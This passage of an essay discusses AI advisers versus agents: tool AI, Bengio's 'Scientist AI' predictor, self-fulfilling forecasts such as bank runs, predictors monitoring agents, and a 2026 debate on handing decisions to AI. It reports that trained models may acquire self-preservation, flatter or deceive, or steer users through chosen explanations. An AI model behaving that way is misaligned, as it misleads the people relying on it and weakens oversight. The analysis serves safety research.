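| Tool | Calculate which action scores best, using existing data | Explain the action, its likely effects and the alternatives |
| Agent | The same | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky distinguished such a tool from the oracles people were discussing at the time, which they imagined as either captive hostile agents or agents that wanted to help. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but people would have no reason to expect it to deceive them deliberately. If it needed more data, it could explain why and let people decide whether to collect it.

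Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, replied that getting an AI to "explain" its advice is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, so a tool that explains its advice must choose what to tell the user. If programmers instructed it to pick the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, it would have to model the user and choose its words for their predicted effect on the user's mind. If they instead scored explanations by how well things turned out, the system might choose a useful falsehood.

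Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have to trust that the protein would fold correctly. No planner can examine every possible action, so its plan depends partly on how it searches, and the designers' choices about that search can steer decisions even if the system has no aims. Much useful software also acts without advising anyone because asking a person would be too slow, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

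He argued that building a tool safely would take much the same expertise as building an agent safely. He did not argue that a tool would be worse, and he accepted that it might turn out to be the best design.

Karnofsky's point about motives holds for a program like Google Maps, whose programmers wrote the scoring and the display separately. It is harder to apply to language models, because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards explanations for their effect on the reader. A tool in Karnofsky's sense also goes beyond the early stages of automation, since it recommends an action. A recommendation can sway people without a motive behind it, as the route suggestions given to airline pilots did.

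### A predictor with nothing at stake

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called **Scientist AI** that would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argue that current training can give models goals nobody chose. A model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive them.

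Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose two theories fit the results of a small drug trial. The first has a 70 per cent chance of being right and implies that a patient has a 10 per cent risk of liver damage. The other has a 30 per cent chance of being right and implies a 50 per cent risk. The answer combines them:

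0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 10 per cent and give no hint of the greater danger.

The latest version is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers. The design tries to achieve this in two ways.

One proposal is to label the training data so that the predictor can tell facts from claims. If a drug company writes that its product is safe, the data record that the company wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. The drug's safety could explain the statement, but so could the company's wish to sell the drug. The predictor can therefore learn how persuasion works without learning to imitate it.

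**Consequence-invariant training** forbids developers from rewarding a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. For example, a vendor could not choose between two finished versions of a sepsis program by how many of their suggestions doctors accepted. The doctors' reactions could still enter a later dataset as facts to explain.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Imagine grouping all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. Then

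probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because the disasters they consider would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. The inequality follows almost directly from how they define C and R, so its usefulness depends on whether both numbers are small, which they support with arguments instead of measurements.

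They acknowledge several other gaps. They say what the labelling of the data must achieve but don't give a finished method. The predictor might also have internal beliefs that it can't express in words, which could in principle hide an aim. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or someone choosing the data or starting assumptions so that honest predictions mislead people. Of the three sources of steering, the design therefore addresses only an aim within the system, leaving out error, design choices and the owner's aims.

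### Honest answers to selected questions

Suppose Scientist AI worked perfectly. A ministry planning a dam asks how likely the dam is to protect a city from floods, and the answer is 90 per cent. Nobody asks about the farms downstream, which have a 70 per cent chance of losing their water supply. The cabinet sees only the flood forecast, which is accurate, and approves the dam. Whoever chose the questions has steered the decision, much as the prosecutor did by choosing which tests to run.

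The cabinet could ask for the reasons behind the forecast. In the 2025 proposal, the system gives its explanation as a summary, and people can ask it to expand on any part. This helps readers who suspect that something is missing, but an explanation of why a dam would stop floods need not mention farms.

Many questions can't be answered with a probability. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people ask language models questions such as whether to quit their job. This use grew between 2023 and 2026 in a sample of 68,000 prompts from public collections. The study also covered 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used AI this way and were unhappy to find out.

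A system like Scientist AI could not determine whether someone should quit their job, because the answer depends on what that person values. It could estimate a 70 per cent chance that they would earn more within five years, or a 40 per cent chance that they would regret leaving within one. Both estimates might be accurate, yet they support opposite choices. The user or the software's designer has to replace the original question with one the system can answer, and the choice of question may affect the person's decision more than the accuracy of the answer.

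Users can also supply the goals that the predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could ask which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. The predictor and its user would together form an agent, even though the predictor only answered questions.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a disinterested answer to a well-chosen question can change the outcome. Suppose a widely trusted AI system publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this year. For every £100 left in the bank, depositors gain £1 in interest if it survives and lose £9 if it fails. They should therefore withdraw if they think the chance of failure is above 10 per cent, where the expected loss (0.10 × £9) equals the expected gain (0.90 × £1). The bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if they stay, but a 98 per cent chance if they all rush to withdraw.

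| Published chance of failure | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay | 2% |
| 8% | Stay | 2% |
| 50% | Withdraw | 98% |
| 98% | Withdraw | 98% |

Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning each is correct once people have reacted to it. One lets the bank survive and the other almost certainly causes it to fail. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one, because both are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0196.

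With slightly different numbers, rewarding accuracy becomes dangerous. If a run on the bank made failure 99 per cent likely, a forecast of 99 per cent would score better, at 0.0099, because the outcome would be more certain. Developers who rewarded the system for forecasts that proved accurate after publication would be rewarding it for causing the run. Consequence-invariant training removes that reward, but someone still has to decide which number to publish.

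The 2025 proposal was to have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist. In this example it would forecast 2 per cent, which would not start a run. But a weaker bank might have a 15 per cent chance of failing with no forecast and no run. That forecast, once published, would exceed depositors' limit of 10 per cent and start a run. It would be correct for a world without the forecast but far too low for the real one. For this bank, the only self-consistent forecast is 98 per cent.

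In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effects of publishing each forecast. Separate code then chooses between self-consistent forecasts using "explicit, audited criteria", such as which is safer. It would choose 2 per cent for the healthy bank. For the weaker one, it could withhold the forecast. The test is how much publication would raise the log-odds of harm compared with saying nothing:

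ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.15/0.85) ≈ 5.6

If that is above a set limit, the system gives no answer. But depositors who knew the rule might take silence as a sign of trouble, as diners do when a restaurant displays no hygiene certificate, and this could start the bank run.

Nearly everyone would agree that the bank should survive, but there is no such agreement about who should win an election. A forecast that a small party has a 5 per cent chance of winning a seat might lead its supporters to vote for someone else, while a forecast of 40 per cent might keep enough of them to make that figure correct. Choosing between these forecasts means helping or harming the party. Bengio and colleagues suggest withholding predictions that would influence an election, though voters might then rely on a worse source.

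Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road only when the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent. The actual chance is 80 per cent if they use the road and 10 per cent if they avoid it, so any forecast would be wrong. The 2026 design would publish roughly the least inconsistent figure, which here is 50 per cent, even though the actual chance would then be 80 per cent.

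### The decision to build agents

Companies already use the leading models as agents, without waiting for an agreed way to build a safe oracle. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Limiting such a model to answering questions would mean giving up work it can already do.

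Supporters of Scientist AI therefore also propose using it to check what agents do. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software update and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a safety system that would also need independent verification and controls on operation. If the predictor's estimate automatically blocks risky actions, it works as a decision, like SCHUFA's score.

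In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly disagreed about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but also that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Dean Ball of OpenAI had attacked what he called a "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably run companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

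Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks letting AI govern is "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products.

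These remarks are mostly about formal authority. Amodei's distinction does not clearly cover a government that makes every decision itself but gets all its analysis from one AI system. The system would neither govern nor complete a task from start to finish, yet it could have a great deal of effective authority. Two people quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) come closer to this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the United Nations about AI making decisions that people no longer understand, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people will lose their grasp of finance, politics and science. But an adviser can also steer people by making a question look simpler than it is, and they then have less reason to be careful than people who know they are confused.

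A month before the dispute, Anthropic published evidence that AI advice can influence decisions. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. In 86 per cent of cases, the analysts chose the option the AI agent had been instructed to favour.
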